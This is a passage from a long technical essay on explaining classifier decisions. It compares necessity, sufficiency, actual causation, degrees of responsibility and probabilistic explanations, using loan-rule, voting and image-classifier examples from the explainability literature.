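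Explanations mostly scored worse when models were retrained so that the test inputs were more familiar. Hase and colleagues searched for good explanations by trying random sets of words and keeping the best. With the retrained models, the comprehensiveness of these sets fell by up to 24 points, and on one dataset their sufficiency worsened by 17 points. Unfamiliar inputs had made it easier to find words that drove the model's confidence to one extreme or the other. Unnatural inputs can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, though the comparison is inexact because a retrained model is strictly a different classifier.

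In *Beyond Sufficiency*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid unnatural inputs altogether when explaining classifiers of time series, such as recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They define sufficiency as the probability that the selected parts of the series preserve the prediction on their own, given that removing them changes it. Necessity is the probability that removing the parts changes the prediction, given that they preserve it on their own. They remove parts by overwriting them with random values that have the same average and spread as the training data at that point.

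Overwriting part of a heart recording can produce a signal that no heart would, so Ma and colleagues' method, TimePNS, estimates necessity from a reconstructed series instead. It learns a set of hidden factors that could have generated the original series, changes one factor at one moment, and calculates how the change would carry over to the other factors and to later moments. It then reconstructs the complete series, gives it to the classifier, and records how far the probability of the original class falls. This score measures lost confidence, although the formal definition counts changed labels. It also depends on how well the model has learned the hidden factors. In one of their tests of the finished explanations, Ma and colleagues still overwrote the input with random values.

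For one epilepsy recording, several methods each selected half of the series. Each selected half preserved the prediction well on its own. Removing the half that an older method, TimeX, selected lowered the model's confidence by 0.001, while removing the half that TimePNS selected lowered it by 0.740. A test of sufficiency alone would have shown little difference between the two methods.

### Which low scores the procedure can explain

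The near-zero sufficiency scores in the 2021 experiment result mostly from the search for counterfactuals. They show only that no top feature guaranteed the decision by itself, which is unsurprising for one feature out of 20 or 222. Some counterfactuals may also combine values that no real bank customer has, because the search treats features as independent.

However, the low sufficiency is partly due to which words LIME selects. Hase and colleagues gave each explanation method the same computing budget, and in nine of ten comparisons their search through random sets of words found explanations of the same size that were more sufficient than LIME's.

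The low necessity scores are harder to attribute to the scoring procedure. No top-ranked feature in German-Credit scored above 50%, even when the researchers requested only one counterfactual, in which case there was no ceiling and a single suitable value was enough. They started from actual test cases, so an odd choice of neighbourhood can't explain the result, and the unfair comparison with seventeen other features doesn't affect a feature's own score. The search may have missed some counterfactuals, but with only one feature to vary, there were few places to miss them.

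FANS gives further evidence because it selects features for both necessity and sufficiency. On Pubmed, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, keeping only the selected parts preserved every prediction. Removing them changed only 43% of predictions, the best result of any method Chen, Cai and colleagues tested. Measuring probabilities would reveal some influence that checking only the predicted labels misses, but in the epilepsy example the model's confidence hardly changed even when half of the series was removed.

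No choice of neighbourhood or replacement makes x2 necessary at (1, 1, 1), although averaging over other contexts can give the guarantor some credit.

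## Features that matter although a backup makes them unnecessary

At (1, 1, 1), the guarantor (x2) is unnecessary because the applicant also has a deposit (x3), and either one would have been enough on top of her income. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Halpern and Pearl illustrate it in *Causes and Explanations* with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. In one version, either match alone would burn the whole forest down. Neither match is necessary, because the forest would still burn without it. Neither therefore counts as a cause under the but-for test, although nothing else started the fire. In the other version, the fire needs both matches, so each is necessary.

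The loan rule combines the two stories. Income is like a match in the second story, because the loan fails without it. The guarantor and the deposit are like the matches in the first. If a low necessity score showed that a feature had nothing to do with the outcome, the same reasoning would show that neither arsonist in the first story had anything to do with the fire. Writers on causation have proposed several tests to avoid this result.

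### Parts of a sufficient set

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie discussed a house fire that experts blamed on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since the house could have caught fire in other ways, or sufficient, since the fire also needed something flammable nearby. But it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

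For a classifier, a feature is an INUS condition if it belongs to a minimal sufficient set that contains other features, and at least one other minimal sufficient set exists. The guarantor, income and the deposit all qualify, because {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} are both minimal sufficient sets. A feature that the rule does not use fails to qualify, because no minimal sufficient set contains it.

For such a condition to be the cause of a particular event, Mackie also required that no other sufficient condition be present at the time. The guarantor meets this requirement at (1, 1, 0) but not at (1, 1, 1), where income and the deposit were also enough. So Mackie supplied the idea that a feature can matter as part of a sufficient set, but his full account doesn't count either match as the cause when both fell.

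The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test leaves out the extra requirement. To pass, something need only have been a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that was actually present, so both matches pass. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) builds a formal definition on this test and gives conditions under which it agrees with his earlier definition with Pearl. He shows that those conditions hold in all the examples the two had considered.

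### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause has several versions. Chockler and Halpern apply the "modified" version, which has three clauses, to classifiers. Let X be a set of variables with their actual values.

- **AC1.** X really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
- **AC2.** Some other values for X would have prevented the outcome, while a set W of other variables (which may be empty) stayed at the values it actually had.
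- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies AC2.

The first clause rules out explaining a bank's approval by a deposit that the applicant never had. The third removes parts of a proposed cause that make no difference, such as an ignored box listed alongside the applicant's income. The second is the but-for test when W is empty. Holding other variables fixed matters when one cause acts before another can. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause.

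Being allowed to hold other features at their actual values makes no difference when a classifier's features are independent. If the applicant loses her guarantor, her deposit stays the same even if we don't hold it fixed. An actual cause is then a minimal set of features whose joint change can alter the decision. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, prove that this is the same as a "contrastive explanation" in the literature on logic-based explanations.

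At (1, 1, 1) there are two actual causes, {x1} and {x2, x3}. The guarantor is only part of a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) acknowledges that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under the modified definition.

The original version was less strict and, within certain limits, let the variables in W take values they did not actually have. If the second arsonist had not used his match, the first match would have decided whether the forest burned, so the original version counts the first match as an actual cause on its own. It treats the guarantor in the same way, since she would have been decisive had there been no deposit. Anything that is part of a cause in the modified version is a cause in the original, so for the guarantor the two versions differ only in whether they name her alone or name the pair. The 2015 paper offers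 usefulness as the best standard available and does not claim that its version is the right one.

Halpern and Pearl also distinguish causing an outcome from explaining it. When either match alone would have started the fire, they count naming one arsonist as a complete explanation, even though that arsonist's match was unnecessary. If the fire needed both matches, each match is a cause, but they deny that naming one arsonist explains the fire, because the listener would still ask who the accomplice was.

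### Degrees of responsibility

None of these tests says how far a redundant feature was from being decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure for this and introduced it with an election. Someone who votes for the winner bears less responsibility for an 11–0 result than for a 6–5 result. The degree of responsibility is

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this feature becomes decisive. At 6–5 each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the responsibility is 1. At 11–0 five other voters would have to switch sides first, so it is 1/6. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, give an equivalent version, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest actual cause that contains the feature. The guarantor belongs to {x2, x3}, so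 her responsibility is 1/2.

| Test at (1, 1, 1) | x1 | x2 | A feature that the rule ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | yes | no | no |
| INUS condition | yes | yes | no |
| Actual cause, modified version | yes | part of one | no |
| Actual cause, original version | yes | yes | no |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The necessity score α for x2 was also 0.5, but only by coincidence, since α depends on how common deposits are among applicants. Responsibility describes a single applicant. At (1, 1, 1), the guarantor's responsibility stays at 1/2 however many other applicants have a deposit, because one change would still make the guarantor decisive.

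When someone is unsure of the facts, the degree of blame is the average responsibility across the possibilities, weighted by how likely each is given what that person knows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates this with a firing squad in which only one marksman has a live bullet. The marksman who fired it has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but before anyone checks the rifles, each marksman's degree of blame is the probability that he had the live bullet. An approved applicant might not know whether the bank recorded her deposit. If she thinks the chances are even, the guarantor's expected responsibility is halfway between 1/2 and 1, or 0.75.

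There is some evidence that people judge in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, describes responsibility as a measure of the "degree of necessity" of a cause. It reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants judged how responsible individual players were for their group's result in a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted these judgements better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer. This bears on the claim that readers take "important" to mean decisive, because the participants gave credit and blame in a more graded way, although they were judging people in a game and not the features of a classifier.

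Computing exact responsibility for images is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method does it quickly for large inputs. The tool ReX therefore estimates responsibility by dividing an image into parts, testing which parts matter, and dividing those again.

### Three voters and a cat

In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern argue that the definition behind the 2021 experiment goes wrong because of redundancy. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues said they were using Halpern's definition, in which an explanation must be a minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome in every context under consideration. Halpern's definition also has a necessity clause, which requires at least one fact in the explanation to be part of an actual cause in each context where the explanation and the outcome both hold. The rest of that cause may lie outside the explanation. The 2021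 version is stricter because it requires the explanation to contain an entire actual cause.

Suppose three people, A, B and C, can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. All three vote for her. "A voted for her" looks like a good explanation of her victory, and Halpern's definition accepts it. A's vote guarantees the win whatever the others do. In every context where A votes, the actual cause consists of all the votes cast, so A's vote is part of it. For example, if A and C vote and B abstains, the cause is A's vote together with C's.

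Under the 2021 definition, "A voted" is not an explanation, because when C votes too, A's vote does not contain a complete cause. Any pair of votes fails for the same reason, since the third person might also have voted. Only "A, B and C all voted" qualifies. Chockler and Halpern think this conflicts with intuition.

The but-for test badly underrates A's vote. If each person is equally likely to vote or abstain, β for A's vote is 1, the highest possible. But A's vote is necessary in only one of the four contexts in which A votes, so its but-for α is 0.25. A's vote would satisfy Halpern's clause in all four.

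Their second example is a picture of a cat. One tool might explain the label by the ears and nose, another by the tail and hind paws, and a third by the front paws and fur. Each explanation is acceptable, but under the 2021 definition only all three together count as one. Most image tools return a single region, which fits Halpern's definition better.

Chockler and Halpern also prove that when features are independent and some combination of values would change the decision, every minimal sufficient set automatically satisfies Halpern's necessity clause. Any minimal set of changes that would alter the decision must include a feature from the sufficient set, because otherwise that set would stay intact and keep the decision as it was. The proof does not work for the stricter clause, as the voting example shows.

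In the loan rule, the stricter clause is harmless for {x1, x2}, because income alone is always an actual cause of an approval. It matters for the guarantor by herself. She is part of an actual cause in both of the approved contexts where she appears, while the but-for test counts only one. Halpern's clause thus separates her cleanly from an ignored feature, but it no longer separates her from income, which also passes every time. To recover that difference one needs a measure such as responsibility. (Halpern also has a graded version of his definition, for explanations that meet the conditions only with some probability.)

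The scores in the 2021 experiment do not depend on this definition, but redundancy changes what we can infer from them. Changing a bank customer's top-ranked feature may have failed to reverse her credit rating because another feature had the same effect.

### How often images have backups

The cat is an invented example, but researchers have found similar cases in real classifiers. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that, for some images, a small patch was enough for the network to recognise the object, yet removing that patch did not lower the network's confidence. The researchers noticed this while developing an earlier method.

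In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked systematically for images in which one set of features could back up another. They divided each of 50,000 images into a grid of 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of the network's original confidence when everything else was hidden. They reported that each image had, on average, about two such sets with no patches in common. That figure is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by image, which shows only one such set for 79% of images and two for 15%, and would put the average nearer 1.2. The breakdown suggests that most images had no complete backup by this standard.

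Newer counts depend heavily on the classifier. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran a similar search on 13 networks and found between 6.8 and 12.6 sufficient sets per image. These sets often overlap. In the network with the most, the average set had 5.5 patches, so 12.6 separate sets would need about 69 patches, but the grid has only 49. Overlapping sets can still act as backups for the patches they don't share. For example, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} share x1, the applicant's income, but x2 and x3 back each other up.

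Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can cope with losing part of an image. A "disjunctive" network needs only a few patches and can use any of several combinations, so when one is hidden it can use another. A "compositional" network bases its decision on many parts together, so losing some of them only lowers its confidence. The older convolutional networks they tested were more disjunctive. Most transformers were more compositional, except those trained to imitate a convolutional network. The researchers traced much of the difference to how the networks rescale signals between layers. Whether a feature has a backup therefore depends partly on the model's design and training, so a patch that is necessary in one network could be redundant in another.

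In about 3,900 ImageNet photographs, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening counted only regions that did not overlap and that the classifier gave the same top label as the whole image.

| Classifier | Images with at least two separate sufficient regions | The same, if each region must keep 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% |
| ConvNeXt | 98% | 13% |
| ViT | 31% | 5% |

Most images have a backup in two of the three classifiers if a region only has to preserve the label, but backups are common only in ResNet50 if it must also preserve the classifier's confidence. Chockler and colleagues also criticise Shitole's method for accepting regions that preserve confidence in the original label even when another label scores higher. This matters little at the 90% setting, where the original label scored highest for 94% of the regions the method found for ResNet50, compared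 with only 2% at a setting close to zero.

In these studies, a region is sufficient if the model keeps the same label when the rest of the image is masked. Other content in the rest of the image could still change the label. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a photograph that ResNet50 labels "ladybug". A small group of its pixels is enough for that label, but revealing at most 20 more pixels of the same photograph changes it to "eft", a young newt. Two separate sufficient regions are therefore good evidence that neither is necessary, but proving it requires masking each region in turn and checking whether the label stays the same.

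An explanation that names a redundant region can still reveal something important about the model. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket". They found three sufficient regions: two that contain part of the racket, and a piece of the player's shorts, for which the classifier's confidence was slightly higher. If the racket makes the shorts unnecessary in this photograph, a tool that reported only necessary features would omit the shorts, and people who rely on the classifier would not learn that it can mistake shorts for a racket.

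Shitole and colleagues tested whether seeing several regions helps people. They showed 60 engineering students ten images, each with two partly hidden versions, and asked which version the network would classify more confidently as the original object. Students who saw a diagram showing up to three sufficient regions and the network's confidence as patches were removed averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10. Those who saw a single heatmap averaged 5.3 or 5.4, depending on the heatmap method, and guessing would give 5. Another 20 students, who saw the regions without the rest of the diagram, scored significantly lower than those who saw the full diagram, so the regions alone do not account for all of the improvement.

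### A person who wants to reverse the decision

Redundant features are a much greater problem for someone who wants to know what to change. Suppose an applicant has no income, no guarantor and no deposit. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her the reason was her lack of a steady income. This reason is true and sufficient for the refusal, since nobody gets the loan without a steady income. She finds a job and applies again, but her sum is now 0.4 and the bank still refuses her.

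The bank had two separate reasons to refuse her, each sufficient, and told her about only one. Her lack of income was not necessary for the first refusal, because the lack of both a guarantor and a deposit would have produced it anyway. A necessity test would have shown her that a job alone would not help. The argument from low necessity is right in her case. An explanation can be accurate, sufficient and minimal and still lead her to spend months on a change that does not affect the decision.

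The degree of responsibility score would have helped her a little. The lack of income has a responsibility of 1/2, so she could work out that she must change one other thing as well, but not which. She needs the modified definition of an actual cause, under which the causes are complete sets of changes. These are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, a job with either a guarantor or a deposit. Under the original definition, the lack of income would have been a cause on its own, which is useful to someone who wants to know what counted against her but not to someone planning a new application.

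The strict clause of 2021 also looks more reasonable when the goal is to change the result. A losing candidate who wanted to know which votes would have to be removed to do that would get little help from "A voted", because she would need all three names. Chockler and Halpern's objection is convincing for a reader who asks why the candidate won, but much less so for one who asks how to reverse the win.

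For images, Kelly and Chockler address this second reader by searching for "complete" explanations, which are sets of pixels that preserve the label when everything else is masked and change it when they are masked. Masking the complete set in the ladybird photograph changes the label to "leaf beetle". A complete set shows both effects for one choice of mask, but it can be far larger than a merely sufficient set.

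### How much of the argument from low necessity survives

When a feature has a backup, it may be true that changing the feature would not have changed the decision, but it does not follow that the feature did not matter. The two matches are enough to show this. The voters and the cat are slightly weaker examples than they seem, because one vote or one region of the cat is sufficient by itself. The guarantor is neither necessary nor sufficient, and neither is a single patch inside one of several sufficient regions. But the definitions treat these cases in the same way, and an applicant whose explanation names the guarantor learns that, with one particular change to her circumstances, the guarantor would have decided the matter.

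The 2021 experiment cannot show how many of its low scores came from backups. A top-ranked feature in German-Credit might have been one of two redundant features, like the guarantor. It might have been too weak to matter without a dozen other changes, or LIME might have ranked it too high. The top three features did better together, as they would if they were backups for each other, but this is weak evidence because a larger set can always change the decision at least as often as any of its members. Finding the smallest actual cause that contains each top-ranked feature would separate these possibilities.

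The defence also weakens as the number of backups grows. Chockler and colleagues describe a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green, applied to an entirely green image. If the image has ten pixels, any five form a minimal sufficient set, which gives 252 such sets, and each pixel has a responsibility of 1/6. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 50,176. Each pixel is still part of an actual cause, but 25,088 others would have to change before it became decisive, so its responsibility is about 1/25,000. A reader would learn almost nothing about why the image got its label from an explanation that named that pixel.

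## Decisions that no small set of features settles

The green-image classifier in effect labels an image by a majority vote of its pixels, so no set smaller than half of them settles the label. Researchers in formal explainability want every explanation to carry a mathematical guarantee, but for decisions like this, the explanations they favour can become too long to read.

### Explanations with a guarantee

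These researchers favour explanations that are minimal sufficient sets, which the field usually calls abductive explanations. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, explicitly equate explanations with abductive explanations. By this standard, LIME's top three features explain a refused loan only if they guarantee the refusal.

The guarantee is useful because someone who knows only that {x1, x2} is sufficient in the loan rule can predict the decision for every applicant with a steady income and a guarantor, which an importance score would not let them do.

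The minimal sufficient sets for a decision also determine its contrastive explanations, which for independent features are the actual causes of the previous section, and vice versa. The minimal sufficient sets are the sets that contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation and would miss one if any feature were removed. The same is true with the roles swapped, so the same features appear in both lists. At (1, 1, 1) in the loan rule, the minimal sufficient sets are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, and the contrastive explanations are {x1} and {x2, x3}.

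### A majority vote among 21 features

Suppose a lender asks 21 yes-or-no questions and approves anyone with at least 11 "yes" answers. An applicant with 15 gets her loan. An explanation that guarantees the approval must name 11 of her "yes" answers, because with only 10 fixed, the other 11 answers could all be "no". Any 11 of the 15 are enough, so there are 1,365 minimal sufficient sets, all the same size.

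No single "yes" was necessary, since she would still have had 14 without it. Five would have had to change before the lender refused her, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/5.

An explanation needs many "yes" answers to guarantee approval, but far fewer to make it highly probable. If the answers that the explanation leaves out are random, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", the chance of approval rises quickly with the first few "yes" answers it includes. The table compares this rule with a second one, parity, under which the lender approves anyone with an even number of "yes" answers.

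| Answers fixed | Chance of the actual decision, majority rule (all fixed at "yes") | Chance of the actual decision, parity rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 83.4% | 50% |
| 5 | 89.5% | 50% |
| 7 | 97.1% | 50% |
| 11 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 50% |
| 21 | 100% | 100% |

The row for four answers matters most for whether an explanation can inform without passing either test. Four of the applicant's "yes" answers are not sufficient, even together. They are also not jointly necessary, because changing all four still leaves her with 11. Yet an explanation that names them and reports the 83.4% lets its reader predict the decision much better than an even guess would.

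A single "yes" among 21 votes has a necessity score α of 0.30 and a sufficiency score β of 0.588, against a base rate of 0.5. Both scores are low, and β is a fair measure of how little one vote reveals about the result.

### Parity

Under the parity rule, changing any one answer switches the count between even and odd and so flips the decision. Every feature is therefore necessary for every decision, and each has an α of 1, the highest possible. But only the full set of 21 is sufficient, and someone who knows 20 of the answers still has no idea what the decision was. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) states the general fact behind this, which is that combining any yes-or-no quantity with an independent fair coin by parity gives another fair coin.

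A high necessity score therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature is informative about the output. An applicant can still use it to reverse a refusal, since changing any one answer will work. In the majority vote, by contrast, a single "yes" makes approval more likely, but changing it usually doesn't change the decision.

The result depends on the answers being evenly balanced. If nine in ten applicants answer "yes" to the last question, someone who knows the other 20 answers can guess the decision with 90% accuracy.

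### Accepting a high probability instead of certainty

Wäldchen and colleagues give the standard definition for sets that only make a decision likely. A set S of features is δ-relevant for an input x if

Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ

where f is the classifier and z is a random input. Setting δ to 1 gives ordinary sufficiency. With independent features, the probability on the left is the sufficiency score β applied to a set, so the definition asks for a set whose β reaches a chosen level.

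Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, argue for this relaxation because human memory is limited. They cite psychological research that people can hold about seven separate items in mind but can reason about only four or five that interact. In their invented loan example, guaranteeing an approval takes six conditions, including citizenship, account age and length of employment. But just two conditions, an income of at least $65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income, might be enough in 98% of cases.

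Making an output very likely can take far fewer features than guaranteeing it. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a rule with 1,000 features, each either 0 or 1. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the rule outputs yes when the weights of the features set to 1 add up to at least 1,250. When every feature is 1, guaranteeing that output takes the first feature and any 250 others. Yet the first alone makes it more than 99.9999% likely, because about 500 of the others will be 1 if they are set at random.

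Subercaseaux and colleagues also prove that a slightly higher δ can require many times more features. For example, in a majority vote among 1,001 voters, fixing 51 votes at "yes" makes a "yes" result about 95% likely, but guaranteeing that result requires fixing 501, which makes the explanation nearly ten times as long.

A longer explanation is not always stronger, because adding a true fact can lower the probability of the decision, although it cannot undo a guarantee. In the vote among 21, seven "yes" answers make approval 97.1% likely. Adding one of the applicant's "no" answers to the explanation lowers that probability to 95.4%.

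### Anchors

Anchors is the best-known practical method of this kind. It produces a rule, such as "income above $65,000 and low debt", and uses sampled cases to estimate the rule's precision, which is how often the decision stays the same when the rule holds.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, find that working from a sample makes explanations much easier to find, but the explanations are no longer guaranteed to be consistent with each other. For example, one rule might fit only approvals in the sample and another only refusals, and a new applicant might satisfy both.

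Cooper and Amgoud also describe a problem that affects even exact methods when features depend on each other. Suppose a classifier reads only feature 21, but in the real world that feature is "yes" exactly when at least 10 of the other 20 are. For an input with every feature at "yes", any 10 of those 20 form a minimal sufficient set, which makes 184,756 sets in addition to feature 21 itself. These sets are logically correct, but they name features the classifier never uses. Cooper and Amgoud propose discarding any set whose cases all fall under another set that covers more cases, which leaves only feature 21.

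### Sufficiency in expectation

A weaker condition concerns the classifier's average output. In *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019) classify cases with missing features, such as a patient who has not had every test, by averaging the classifier's output over the values that the missing features might take, given the known ones. They use the same calculation to explain a classification, removing features for as long as the average still gives the original result.

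If the average only has to stay on the same side of 0.5, the condition is weak. Under majority vote, one "yes" out of 21 meets it, because it raises the average output to 0.588. Under parity, only the full set of 21 does. Sufficiency in expectation therefore distinguishes a feature that makes the output more likely from one that gives no information about it, but readers would need the average itself to see how much more likely the output becomes.

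Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study a version that also averages over the inputs being explained. This amounts to measuring how often the classifier gives the same label to two random inputs that match on the chosen features. Under the loan rule, two random applicants get the same decision 53% of the time. The figure rises to 56% if they match on whether they have a guarantor, 81% if they match on income, and 88% if they match on both.

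Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when one adds a feature. That makes it easier to work with, but it describes the classifier as a whole. Applicants without an income are always refused, so income alone determines their decision. The applicant at (1, 0, 0) has an income but is refused, and knowing only her income would suggest the wrong decision, because three quarters of applicants with an income are approved. The 81% includes both groups, so it doesn't explain the decision in either.

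### What these sets cost to find

Checking a single set is usually easy. By a standard statistical bound, which Subercaseaux and colleagues use, about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate the set's probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many features there are. The difficulty is the number of possible sets. With 21 features there are about two million, and with 222, as in the hospital data, there are too many for any computer to try.

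Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a small δ-relevant set exists is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems that combine a search over candidates with a counting problem for each one. Allowing some error in the probability removes the counting problem but not the search. Naming all d features is a trivial solution, at most d times longer than necessary. Wäldchen and colleagues also show that no fast method can guarantee a much better result in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

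The following results distinguish a minimal set, which no longer settles the decision if any feature is removed, from the smallest set that settles it. "Fast" means that the time required grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

| Set sought | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, with certainty | fast | hard |
| Smallest, with certainty | hard | harder still |
| Minimal, with probability δ | hard | hard |
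| Smallest, with probability δ | hard even to approximate | hard even to approximate |
| Minimal, on average over inputs | fast if features are independent | fast for a fixed dataset |

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas et al., 2022) proves that, surprisingly, a minimal set of features is harder to find in a decision tree when the set only has to make the decision likely than when it has to guarantee it. If the set must guarantee the decision, one can drop features one at a time until no more can be dropped. If it only has to make the decision likely, this procedure can stop too early. For example, a rule might give "yes" when two traffic lights are both red or neither is, with each light independently equally likely to be red, amber or green. When both are red, fixing both guarantees "yes". Fixing only one gives "yes" a probability of one third, but fixing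 neither gives it five ninths. With a target of 50%, the procedure keeps both lights because it can't drop either one alone, even though dropping both would meet the target.

One response is to accept sets from which no single feature can be removed. Izza and colleagues show in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) that such sets can be found quickly for decision trees and several other kinds of classifier. Another response is to restrict the model, as Subercaseaux and colleagues do with rules that add up weighted yes-or-no features. They sort the features by how strongly each supports the decision and take them from the top until the estimated probability is high enough. This is fast if the user accepts a δ slightly different from the one requested, though they say that even 500 features can take a lot of computation at a fairly modest precision.

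Koriche and colleagues instead explain a decision by looking for a weighted sum of at most k features that exactly reproduces the model's output for the case in question. In their example, a model offers a borrower an interest rate of 8%. Her low debt lowers the rate by 3 points and her short credit history raises it by 11. A list of the two features alone would not show that one lowered the rate and the other raised it.

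They measure how often such an explanation fails on other inputs with the same weighted sum. This error is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the error of the weighted sum as an approximation to the model, where σ controls how close the sampled inputs stay to the original. For seven features (k = 7) and uniformly random inputs, the multiplier is 128, so the bound is useful only if the approximation is excellent. At σ = 3, where most samples differ from the original in few features, the multiplier is about 1.4. In their experiments, their explanations had lower errors than LIME's at the same limit on the number of features, so LIME's explanations could have been more accurate without being longer.

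### The parts of an image

Researchers can measure how many features an image classifier's decision takes. Kelly and Chockler measured the sizes of sufficient sets of pixels and of complete sets, which are necessary as well as sufficient. They also looked for complete sets that reproduce the classifier's original confidence, to four decimal places by default. The pixels they add to match that confidence are called adjustment pixels.

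Finding the smallest such sets exactly is intractable, so Kelly and Chockler approximate them. The tool ReX ranks the pixels by estimated responsibility. A program then copies them in that order onto a blank image while masking them in the original. It stops when the classifier gives the copy the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the masked image. The researchers repeated this with rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM, a tool that uses the network's internal layers, for three classifiers and three collections of photographs.

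| Ranking | Average size of a sufficient set | Average size of a complete set at the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 2,173 pixels (4% of the image) | 53% of the image |
| LIME | 7,037 pixels (14%) | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | from 2,561 pixels (5%) on ResNet50 to 30,465 (61%) on Swin_t | 59% |

A small part of a photograph is thus usually enough for the label, but it takes more than half to account for the whole output. The second figure is nearly the same for all three rankings, which suggests that it reflects the classifiers more than the tools. It may still be too high, because the method adds pixels in a fixed order and requires a very close match in confidence.

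A set of pixels can be sufficient for a label even when the classifier's confidence is very low. ResNet50 labels one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of its pixels is enough for the same label, but at a confidence of only 0.04. The complete set raises the confidence to 0.757, and masking it changes the label to "toilet seat". To get back to exactly 0.6, Kelly and Chockler had to add adjustment pixels, bringing the total to 82% of the image. These pixels lowered the confidence, although ResNet50 also labels them "washbasin" when they are shown alone.

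Masking a complete set of pixels can also show what those pixels contributed. ResNet50 labels one photograph as a colobus monkey. When the complete set, which includes the muzzle, is masked, the label changes to "guenon", another kind of monkey. This change shows that the rest of the picture was enough for the model to identify a monkey, and that the masked pixels let it identify the species. A list of sufficient pixels alone would not show this.

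### Small sets that mean nothing to people

A short explanation doesn't help if nobody can understand it. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, made confident predictions with 95% of an image masked, when people could no longer recognise anything in the remaining pixels. They called this overinterpretation. On ImageNet, a larger collection, pixels from the border of each photograph were enough to train and test a classifier.

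The researchers left the visible pixels unaltered, whereas someone trying to fool a network would change them. These pixels formed what the researchers call "valid statistical patterns of the benchmark", so the networks had learned something true about the photographs but probably not about the objects in them. Combining several networks and hiding random parts of the input each reduced the problem.

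These findings count against sufficiency as a measure of how informative an explanation is. Scattered pixels can score perfectly on sufficiency without helping a person understand why the label was "ship". But they give someone auditing the model valuable evidence that it doesn't need a recognizable ship in the image to produce that label.

In later work, Kelly and Chockler say they don't claim that their explanations are easier for people to interpret. They aim to find which pixels produce the model's behaviour. They also let the user set a minimum confidence, because sets of pixels with very low confidence can make poor explanations.

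Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, try to build classifiers whose chosen features have to be informative. They first describe how such a system can classify accurately using uninformative features. Suppose one program selects part of an image, a second classifies the image from that part alone, and the two train together. Sea and sky are equally common in pictures of boats and islands, so neither reveals the class. But if the first program always selects sea for boats and sky for islands, the second can classify every image correctly. Each selection is then sufficient for the label, but only because the two programs have learned the same arbitrary code.

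Their solution adds a third program that selects parts of the image to make the classifier give the wrong answer. It can send sky from a picture of a boat, so the code stops working, and the classifier learns to answer "don't know" when a part fits both classes. The first program must then select something that distinguishes boats from islands. The researchers use how often the classifier succeeds and how often the third program causes a wrong answer to calculate a minimum for how much the selected features reveal about the class. They tested this on two small datasets where they could check the answer directly.

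## What a Shapley value says about a feature that is neither necessary nor sufficient

A defender of LIME and SHAP can reply that necessity and sufficiency are the wrong tests, because an attribution measures contribution, which is how much a feature adds to the output on average across many situations. On this view, the guarantor can count as contributing to the approval even though the applicant could have got the loan without her. The reply is most precise for SHAP because the Shapley value it uses has an exact formula.

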